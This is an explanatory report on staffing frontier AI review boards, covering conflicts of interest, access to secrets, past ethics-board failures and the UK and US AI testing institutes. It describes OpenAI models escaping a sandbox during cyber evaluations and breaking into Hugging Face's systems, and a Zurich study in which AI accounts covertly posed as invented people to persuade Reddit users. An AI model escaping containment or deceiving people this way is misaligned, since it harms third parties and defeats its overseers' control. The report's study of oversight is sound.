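# Staffing Frontier AI Review Boards: Technical Expertise, Conflicts of Interest and Access to Secrets

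## What an AI review board does and why it is hard to staff

An AI review board is a standing group that examines proposed work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Depending on its powers, the board advises on the work, approves it or stops it. Other fields have had such bodies for decades, such as the institutional review boards (IRBs) that must approve research on human subjects before a study starts. AI has no settled equivalent. Company committees, government testers and outside evaluators do parts of the job, and they recruit from the same small group of people who understand how frontier models work. Many of those people earn their living from the companies that make the models.

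### What a board could review

The smallest thing a board could review is a single experiment, such as a test of whether an unreleased model can break into computers. A larger one is a training run, the expensive process that sets the learned numbers, or weights, that make up a model. After training, a company may use the model internally for months, to write code or do research, before any customer sees it. Public release comes last and gets most of governments' attention.

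A board that reviewed only releases would have had no say in the decisions that led to one of the most serious incidents of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed the decisions that came before. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. A board with authority over experiments would have had two clear chances to intervene, but only a few days each time to work out what the activity meant.

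OpenAI's rules differ on how early review should begin. The *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest danger level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases.

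### Advising, approving and stopping

An advisory board gives advice that decision-makers don't have to follow. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of directors, oversees those decisions.

That committee can also stop a release, a power OpenAI agreed to with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. Such requests can hold up a release without a vote, so the committee needs members who know which data to ask for. Without that knowledge, they may never find a reason to call a vote.

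The power to approve work and the power to stop it make different demands on a board. If work cannot start without the board's approval, the board needs enough qualified members to review every case. A board that can only stop work has fewer cases to decide, but its members have to notice problems themselves, so they need ongoing information about what is happening inside the company.

A decision can also fall between yes and no. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposed a closed list of outcomes for government review of new models: proceed, proceed with conditions, deploy to a limited group, delay for a fixed time while more evidence comes in, or restrict the model under a named legal authority. The middle options require more work from reviewers than a veto does, because somebody has to write conditions that would reduce the danger.

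### Who reviews frontier AI in December 2026

Companies decide most cases themselves. Under its 2026 framework, OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable and writes down its reasons, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and from external experts "as available and appropriate". Google DeepMind set up a similar internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council. Internal committees can see almost everything, but they answer to the managers whose projects they judge. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a different weakness: its members are part-time directors, and in September *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own.

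Governments test models too. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. In the European Union, this is the job of the European Commission's AI Office.

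Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a company's models or check its safety practices. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that examines some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Demand for evaluators is about to grow because six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

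### Whether an outside body can legally stop a project

Governments in the European Union and the United States have legal means to withdraw a model from users, but neither jurisdiction has a body with express power to approve an experiment or training run before it starts.

The European power is the clearer of the two. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce risk where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission's guidance describes talks with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

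American law is less clear. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The legal journal Just Security argued that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to require either.

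Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control rules instead. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The shutdown lasted nineteen days. Later in June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for clearance before a general release.

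*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, called the result licensing in all but name. That seems a fair description of how companies now behave. It is less clear who reviews models or by what standard, because the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions*. An export control letter can also make a model unavailable without any board having examined it.

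Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for an outside standards body to test models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, welcomed the proposal's general form but said it left open how the body would be funded and whether it would have guaranteed access to models. They also named talent as the body's scarcest resource.

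### Expertise, independence and access

Whatever its powers, a board needs members with enough technical expertise to tell whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. They must also be independent, with no stake in the decision. And they need access to unreleased models, internal test results and details of training methods. Much of this is proprietary information that would help a competitor, and some of it may be classified.

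Meeting two of these tends to rule out the third, as the Commerce Department found when it looked for someone to run CAISI in the spring of 2026. It chose Collin Burns, who had done frontier research at Anthropic and OpenAI and would have had access to models from five companies in the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It appointed Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

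Burns was removed because of the same experience that qualified him for the post, though hostility to Anthropic may explain the removal better than any general concern about conflicts of interest. The administration was in a bitter legal fight with the company at the time.

Waiting after a researcher leaves a lab only partly solves the problem. The researcher can sell any shares and let old loyalties fade, but training methods change quickly, so their knowledge becomes outdated. Recruiting people who never worked in industry creates a different problem, because companies grant outsiders access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues described. An evaluator who hopes for access to the next release has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which can weaken the evaluator's independence.

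### Kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could bias a reviewer's judgment, whether or not it does. Eight kinds come up in AI review.

| Kind of conflict | What it covers | Likely effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The reviewer works for the company under review, or for a firm that does business with it | Too lenient |
| Past employment | The reviewer used to work there and keeps friends, loyalties or grievances | Either way |
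| Hoped-for employment | The reviewer would like a job there later | Too lenient |
| Equity | The reviewer owns shares or share options in the company | Too lenient |
| Research funding | The company pays for the reviewer's research, students or institute | Too lenient |
| Free computing or model access | The reviewer's work depends on computing credits or early access from the company | Too lenient |
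| Tie to a competitor | The reviewer works for, owns part of or takes money from a rival | Often too harsh |
| Intellectual commitment | The reviewer has staked a reputation on a view about the method or its dangers | Either way |

Several possible conflicts of interest are already visible. In 2026, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain flagged this as a possible conflict. Hatheway noted that METR receives computing credits from the labs it works with. University researchers often depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, which influences the questions they choose to study. A reviewer's hope of being hired by a lab is harder to spot because it leaves no record. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers in evaluation, so that the work is not a "waystation" to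 a job at a frontier company.

Ties to a competitor usually bias a reviewer against the company under review. Someone with shares in a rival gains if the board delays a release, and learns the company's secrets while reviewing it. This makes it harder to staff a board with experts from other labs, which would otherwise be an obvious solution. They would understand the material very well, but they could be unfairly strict, or too lenient if their own employers wanted permission for the same thing.

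Intellectual commitment is the hardest conflict of interest to remove. Anyone who has studied a method for years has probably formed a view of it, so a rule against members with views would exclude most of the experts. A board can at least ask members to declare their published positions and avoid choosing people who all hold the same one.

### Five views on staffing, and where they part

There are five main views on who should sit on these boards:

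- Permanent technical staff: governments should employ full-time specialists, pay them well enough to stay and bar them from holding a stake in the industry.
- Rotating academic panels: boards should draw on university researchers for short terms or single cases, much as science funders do when they judge grant proposals.
- Independent evaluation organizations: the work should go to outside bodies that test models for a living and can build up skills over many reviews.
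- Company-linked experts in limited roles: people with industry ties should explain the technology and answer questions, under rules that keep them away from the final decision.
- Lay members: boards should include people who are not specialists in the work, because deciding how much risk the public should bear is not a purely technical matter.

A board could combine several of these, and supporters of one view often accept parts of another. They disagree on five questions. The most basic is how many qualified reviewers remain once a board removes everyone with a conflict. A strict rule does little harm if plenty remain, but it may empty the board if they don't. Another question is whether a conflict harms a reviewer's judgment more than expertise helps it. People who disagree on that will also disagree on whether a reviewer may hold shares in an AI company or must sell them first.

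The remaining two questions concern a board's dealings with the companies. The first is whether people lent or funded by industry can review it. These include secondees, who work for one body while often still being paid by another. The second is whether companies and governments can safely show secret material to outside reviewers. If they cannot, even a board of well-qualified people with no conflicts of interest would have to rely on whatever the company chose to tell it.

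## How ethics boards have judged internet, big-data and AI research

University ethics boards have reviewed experiments on websites, networks and social media for more than a decade, often without a member who works with the technology. Their record is useful for AI review boards, which would constantly face unfamiliar methods. Four cases stand out: a Facebook experiment on users' emotions, a project called Encore that measured internet censorship, deliberately flawed code that University of Minnesota researchers sent to the Linux project, and a University of Zurich experiment on AI persuasion on Reddit. All four experiments went ahead and caused an outcry, but the boards' share of the blame varies widely.

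### Three studies that boards treated as outside their remit

Under the federal rules that American IRBs apply, a human subject is a living person whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. A study with no such subjects doesn't need an IRB's approval, even if it could hurt people.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them. It hid some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another, then checked whether the mood of the users' own posts changed. Researchers from Cornell University helped design the study and published it with a Facebook colleague in 2014. Cornell said its ethics board had seen no need for a review because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the university's researcher had access only to the results.

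That left nobody outside Facebook to ask whether users had agreed to take part. Academics, lawyers and politicians criticized the company, which defended the research but later admitted conducting it in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Adding data scientists to Cornell's board would probably not have changed its decision, which depended on who had collected the data and not on how the experiment worked.

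Encore, which computer scientists Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster published in 2015, was harder to understand. Website owners added a few lines of code to their pages. Each visitor's browser then quietly tried to fetch a file from another site that a government might be blocking, and reported whether it succeeded. The method could measure censorship in many countries without recruiting volunteers. It could also make people in repressive countries appear to have visited banned sites when they had only opened an unrelated web page.

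Burnett and Feamster reported that the boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton declined to review Encore formally because it collected no personally identifiable information and so wasn't human-subjects research. The conference that accepted their paper printed a statement of its own ethical concerns at the top. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (Amin, Athar and colleagues, 2025), an interviewee describes a study that is evidently Encore, and says a board checked it for the usual dangers of psychology experiments, found none and approved it. This second-hand account conflicts with Burnett and Feamster's report that the boards declined to review the study. In both accounts, the reviewers considered what the researchers might learn about visitors but overlooked what the visitors' own governments might conclude.

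In the Minnesota case, the researchers consulted their board too late for its review to matter. They wanted to know whether an attacker could slip security holes into open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They sent flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers hadn't realized that they were experimenting on people without consent, and they had no IRB approval.

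Peer reviewers later advised the researchers to contact their IRB, which ruled that the work was not human-subjects research. The board seems to have treated the work as a study of software, but the experiment also tested whether Linux maintainers would notice the flaws, and it took up their time without their permission. A leading security conference accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it in 2021 after the maintainers protested and banned contributions from the university.

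### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The Zurich committee, by contrast, reviewed the study and spotted several of its main problems. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the committee received an application in April 2024 for a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse". Only one of the project's four studies used AI bots.

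The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice, which the university later described to 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), was not legally binding. According to Swissinfo, the lead researcher started the experiment after leaving the university in September. The university has argued that responsibility therefore lies with the researchers.

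From November 2024 to March 2025, AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Neither the users nor the moderators knew. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' short summary of early results, describes the method. For some posts, a separate model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the main model could tailor its argument. These personalized comments earned the marker that users award to convincing replies 18% of the time, compared with 3% for human commenters.

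The AI accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' account in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. Their summary said the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

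It is less clear how much the committee knew about the method. The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, accused the researchers of switching from the "values based arguments" in their original plan to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. Even if the researchers did this, they may not have broken a firm rule. The committee's procedures, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), state only that researchers "should" apply again when a change raises a new ethical problem.

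The invented identities were at least partly foreseeable. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a planned prompt that told the model not to lie about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona" and share details of past experiences. Someone who had worked with language models would probably have asked to see the prompt and then asked which personas the model was likely to choose. Willison also criticized the science, noting that the experiment may have shown only that people argue better when they can invent a life story.

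Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist. In her view, this probably took the study out of the low-risk category. Had she reviewed the application, she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing after which participants could withdraw their data.

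The committee didn't need to predict it, though, because the forum banned AI-generated comments. Researchers who followed the advice to comply with the platform's rules could not have run this experiment without the moderators' agreement.

The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. After the story spread, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The instructions for applicants that followed in September, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), require researchers who collect data covertly to debrief participants straight afterwards and get their written consent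 to use the data. The instructions contain no specific rules for AI or for experiments in online communities.

### How much a lack of expertise explains

A lack of expertise was probably the main problem in the Encore case and contributed to two others. It doesn't explain the Facebook study, where the rules allowed a company to run the experiment and a university to publish it without anyone reviewing the whole study. In Zurich, the committee may have underestimated what the AI would do, but the larger problem was that the researchers could ignore its advice.

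The Minnesota board learned about the experiment too late to stop it. But when the board did review the work, a member who knew how open-source projects operate might have recognized the maintainers as subjects. Encore's boards also gave a legal reason for declining to review the study, but that reason depended on how they understood its method. A board has to understand what a study does to people before it can decide whether the study involves them. Some decisions that look like a narrow reading of the rules may therefore result from a lack of expertise.

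These four studies are well known because their problems became public, so they can't show how often boards fail. A board that talks a researcher out of a bad idea doesn't make the news, and neither does one that approves a harmful study nobody notices.

For AI review, the other two causes are easier to fix. A board's founders can write its remit to cover experiments without human subjects and give it the power to stop them, and both changes would be necessary. The OpenAI cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in had no human subjects, so an ordinary IRB would have had no reason to review them. Under federal rules, IRBs also aren't supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, a gap that Stanford's Ethics and Society Review was meant to fill. But a charter can't supply people who understand the work, so a lack of expertise may be the hardest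 problem for a new board to solve, even if it caused only a minority of past failures.

### Evidence from surveys and interviews

Broader research suggests that boards have the most trouble with fields they rarely review. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 English-language studies of who sits on ethics boards and how boards train their members. Nineteen were surveys and 13 were interview studies. Sixteen of the 38 covered only the United States.

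Twenty-one of the 38 studies in the review dealt with scientific expertise. Only a few concluded that boards were short of it in general. Gaps were reported far more often when researchers asked about particular areas, such as social science, neuroscience, data science and cutting-edge technology. That fits the internet cases, but the review covers where people report gaps and doesn't measure how often a gap led to a bad decision. Its literature search also dates from February 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

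Two interview studies cover research closer to AI. In one, Amin and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 26 researchers in a European group that studies how the internet works, for example by sending test messages to millions of addresses. Many felt that boards lacked the technical knowledge to find hidden risks and often approved projects without fully understanding them. One researcher described a board that another institute had created for its medical faculty. The board had no computer scientist, and the researcher said its members had "no idea what we were talking about".

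Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, most of them in the United States and Europe, who likewise reported that most boards can't advise on more technical designs and usually don't review them in detail. The team also read all 1,154 papers that the field's four leading conferences published in 2024. Of the 1,038 papers that did not involve human subjects, only 52 mentioned approval from a review board. Much of this work posed little danger, but the count shows how rarely boards see technical security research.

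Both studies used small samples of volunteers, and people who have to submit their work to a board may not describe the board fairly. Several participants complained about delays, as one would expect from busy researchers. The complaint that boards approve research too easily is more convincing, because a lax board makes a researcher's work easier.

Expert reviewers would not catch every risk either. One of Amin and colleagues' interviewees recalled a scan that overwhelmed a router misconfigured to answer for billions of addresses. Another recalled a doctoral student whose test briefly cut their whole institute off from the internet. Both incidents involved specialists working with other specialists. A third researcher doubted that a board could judge risks that people in the field struggled to judge.

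### How boards rate themselves

Chairs of IRBs are more positive about their boards than the researchers are. In *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues (2025) surveyed IRB chairs at the American medical schools and hospitals that receive the most federal health research money. Of 259 eligible chairs, 148 responded between November 2022 and April 2023. The questions concerned early trials of new drugs, where, as in tests of new AI models, the board has to judge the danger before anyone has much experience of the product.

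Two thirds of the chairs found these trials harder to assess than later ones. Even so, 91% thought their board did an excellent or very good job of weighing risks and benefits. But 38% did not feel "very prepared" to analyze the risks to participants, and 42% did not feel very prepared to judge how much useful knowledge a trial would produce.

Most of the chairs who expressed doubts probably answered "mostly prepared", since the average score across five such questions was 13.1 out of 15. The answers therefore don't show that a third of boards are unprepared. The more serious limit is that chairs were grading their own boards. Nobody checked the boards' decisions against what happened to patients, so the 91% figure measures the chairs' confidence and wouldn't reveal risks their boards had overlooked.

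Experience seems to make boards better prepared. Boards that had reviewed no early-phase trials in the previous year averaged 11.4 on preparedness, while those that had reviewed ten or more averaged 13.6. Repetition may only make boards more confident, and the busiest boards may belong to institutions with more specialists. Still, the pattern is a reason to prefer a few AI boards with many cases over a separate board at every company or university that might review a major training run once or twice a year.

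Nearly all the drug board chairs took some reassurance from knowing that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared a drug for human testing. AI experiments and training runs get no such clearance, so an AI board would have to find more of the expertise itself. It would also depend heavily on documents from the company, as drug boards already do. Among the chairs, 73% said their boards relied to a great extent on the sponsor's own summary of the evidence.

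### Why boards rarely call consultants

A board doesn't need members from every field if it can consult outside experts. American rules allow IRBs to invite outside specialists, who can't vote. Zurich's rules allow the chair to bring in experts whenever the committee lacks the necessary knowledge. Tumilty and colleagues found that outside experts helped when boards used them, but found little research on how often boards do so.

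The survey of chairs suggests that boards seldom consult outside experts. Only 8% said their boards relied to a great extent on outside experts when assessing early trials, while 63% said the same of their own members' expertise. Among chairs whose boards reviewed neurological studies, 72% said they rarely looked for outside expertise. Critics of adding expert seats can fairly reply that boards should first use their existing power to consult outsiders. Consultants are also easier to find than members, since a specialist who would never join a committee for four years might agree to read one application.

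These figures don't prove neglect, because 79 percent of the boards that reviewed neurological studies had a member with expertise in neurological disease and so had less need for a consultant. Low use of consultants is more worrying on a board like the one at the medical faculty, where nobody could understand the application.

Such a board may not realize that it needs help. An accurate description of Encore could sound harmless, because a web page asks a browser to load a small file from another site, which ordinary pages do constantly. The chair would see a reason to consult somebody only if they already knew most of what a consultant would explain: that the other site might be illegal to visit, that a government could log the request, and that the log wouldn't show who had chosen to make it.

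Applicants can make a board's job harder. One of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees had seen researchers give a board as little information as possible to get a quick approval. At the University of Zurich, some studies may never reach the committee, because researchers use the *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) to assess their own study and then decide whether to apply. Honest researchers can get this wrong, as the Minnesota team did when they overlooked the people who received their patches.

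One solution is to require a specialist's opinion for certain kinds of work, such as any study in which a language model talks to people who don't know it is a model, instead of leaving the decision to the chair. More than two thirds of the surveyed chairs said extra support, such as a standard process for weighing risks and benefits, would be valuable. A requirement to consult a specialist would have applied to the Zurich study. It would be less reliable for methods nobody had thought of when the board wrote the requirement, and in frontier AI those may be the most important.

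Another solution is to have at least one or two members who know the field well enough to recognize a strange application and know whom to ask about it, even if they don't understand every method. This is probably the best argument for expert seats even on a board that uses consultants well. Filling one or two such seats also requires far fewer people than filling a whole board with specialists.

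Security researchers have tried a third approach, review by people from their own field. After the Linux affair, leading conferences set up research ethics committees to examine papers that raise concerns. The members understand the methods, but they see a study only once it is finished. One of Amin and colleagues' interviewees objected that any harm has already happened by then. A similar committee for AI would need to see plans before an experiment began, so companies would have to show it unpublished work.

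Consultants can't solve the independence problem either, because those who understand frontier AI would come from the same small group as the board's members. At Zurich, consultants must keep what they read confidential, and the chair must name them to the project leader, who can object before they start. An AI company would want the same right, and could use it to keep out a competitor's employee or a critic.

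## The case for permanent technical staff

A government can avoid depending on outside consultants by hiring its own specialists. Supporters want full-time public employees to review frontier AI. These employees would understand the models about as well as a company's researchers do, but would gain nothing if the company succeeds. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK's AI Security Institute as prime minister, gave the basic reason in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

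Because an employer pays reviewers a salary, it can also require them, within the limits of the law, to sell their shares in AI companies and give up outside work. A professor who reads two applications a year for a part-time panel would probably refuse those terms.

Security clearance is another reason to prefer permanent staff. Some posts at the UK institute require clearance that depends on at least two years of UK residence, plus willingness to undergo a more intrusive check called Developed Vetting, according to an advert copied on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. Once a government has vetted a full-time employee, that person can work on secret reviews for years. If it convened a new panel for each model, it would have to vet people each time, often with a release date approaching.

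Permanent staff also see models from several competing companies, which hardly anyone inside a lab can do. The UK institute has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on the same 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. An Anthropic employee could tell whether a new model beat the company's last one on such a test, but would know much less about how a rival's unreleased model had done. Full-time reviewers also get a steady supply of cases, which seemed to make drug-trial board members feel better prepared.

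### How Britain recruited its testers

The UK institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million and few people who had worked on frontier models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recruited from companies, universities and nonprofits. By September the team included researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, became the first research director.

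The taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience at the frontier of AI. The total was over 50 years, which the taskforce said was a tenfold increase in 11 weeks. By this measure, the British state had therefore started with about five years, perhaps the experience of one or two people.

The New York Times put the AI Security Institute at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while the institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Its budget is £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October.

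Applicants have to show that they know the technology. In its *Misuse Red Team* advert, the AI Security Institute sought someone with hands-on research experience with large language models to attack the safeguards on AI models. The likely selection stages included a research interview and a technical assessment. The institute offered access to models before release, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish. The advert also mentioned colleagues who had come from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

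The advert is less clear about conflicts of interest. It covers criminal record checks, security clearance and the general Civil Service Code, but not whether an applicant with OpenAI or Anthropic shares would have to sell them. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after joining, a decision he called "expensive". The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Few people would give up a gain like that for a government job, so a strict rule on selling shares may exclude many of the most experienced candidates.

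### Government pay and lab pay

Most of the institute's offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, though senior leaders can earn more. The New York Times reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. It didn't say whether those packages covered one year or several, but a lab salary of $2 million a year would be about ten times the top of the institute's published scale.

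The institute already supplements civil service salaries to hire technical staff. At the top grade, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 raises pay from a base salary of £74,605 to £145,000. The government also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that grade. The allowance doesn't count toward the pension, so the contribution is about 15% of total pay.

Maximum pay hasn't kept up with the market either. The older advert on IT Jobs Watch also offered up to £145,000, with a lower base salary and a larger allowance.

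### The American institute

The US counterpart has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

CAISI, the American center, is much smaller than the British institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written before Chris Fall resigned as director in July, reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding. The staffing ratio suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and the funding comparison also counted part of a temporary loan from a federal technology fund.

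Staff quality seems to be less of a problem. Transformer described CAISI as having some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's language models. Even so, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that British testers had found and none that CAISI had found. The comparison is crude, because companies need not publish everything government testers report, but it is consistent with the difference in resources.

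Permanent posts have also been less secure than their name suggests. The AI institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Lawfare reported that the administration planned that month to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal probation typically lasts a year, and Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation. A new agency is therefore especially at risk of losing its recently hired experts when the government changes.

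The center survived, but Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios at the time that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November the center still had no permanent director.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Fall got the job only because the administration removed its first choice, Collin Burns, after a few days in April 2026. Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to a LinkedIn profile that MeriTalk cited, and the administration reportedly removed him because of his job there.

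Accounts differ on whether Burns had started. The Daily Signal, which first reported Fall's selection on 23 April, said that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. An earlier version of its article had said that Burns would leave CAISI. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into his tenure. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, gave the same figure in an August letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

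Both versions could be true, since a new official may spend the first week on paperwork. But MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns was asked to resign, which would make little sense if he had never held the post.

The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic that had little to do with Burns. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply chain risk. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model anyway.

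If officials were worried about an ordinary conflict of interest, they could have taken the milder step of requiring Burns to sell any Anthropic shares and stay out of decisions about the company's models. The Daily Signal, MeriTalk and Transformer did not report whether he owned such shares or had given them up. Recusal would have been awkward because Anthropic made some of the models that most concerned the government, but a deputy could have reviewed Anthropic's models while Burns handled the other companies.

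The episode may also discourage other recruits. A lab researcher who takes a government post gives up a high salary and perhaps a large shareholding. Burns's removal showed that the researcher could then lose the post within a week, for a reason the government could have seen on a résumé before hiring.

### Low pay and short stays

Critics of in-house review doubt that governments can keep good people at these salaries. The UK institute has hired researchers from leading companies and universities without matching lab pay, which partly addresses this concern. Xander Davies, who co-leads its misuse testing, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. People in such posts get early access to several companies' models and some influence over policy, which a lab job may not offer.

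Governments could also pay more. Giving 100 researchers at the top of the British scale another £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions, a little over a fifth of the institute's current budget. They would still earn far less than the best-paid lab employees, but the offer might attract people who are willing to take a large pay cut but can't afford an enormous one. The bigger obstacle may be political, because ministers would have to defend paying these researchers several times as much as most civil servants.

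Money wouldn't necessarily make people stay. Some of the institute's staff call their work a "tour of duty", which implies going back. The institute's leadership has changed too. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, stepped back from her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

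When technical staff leave, an agency keeps only some of what they learned. The UK institute has built testing software called Inspect, which it shares publicly, and a new employee can use it to rerun an old test on a new model. But an experienced reviewer may also remember that a company once explained away a similar result, and the next reviewer will know this only if somebody wrote it down.

### Outdated knowledge and future jobs

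Former lab researchers' knowledge of training methods goes out of date, and working at the UK institute may not keep it current. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create their top models. The institute, however, says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be accurate if companies explain their general approach but withhold the details.

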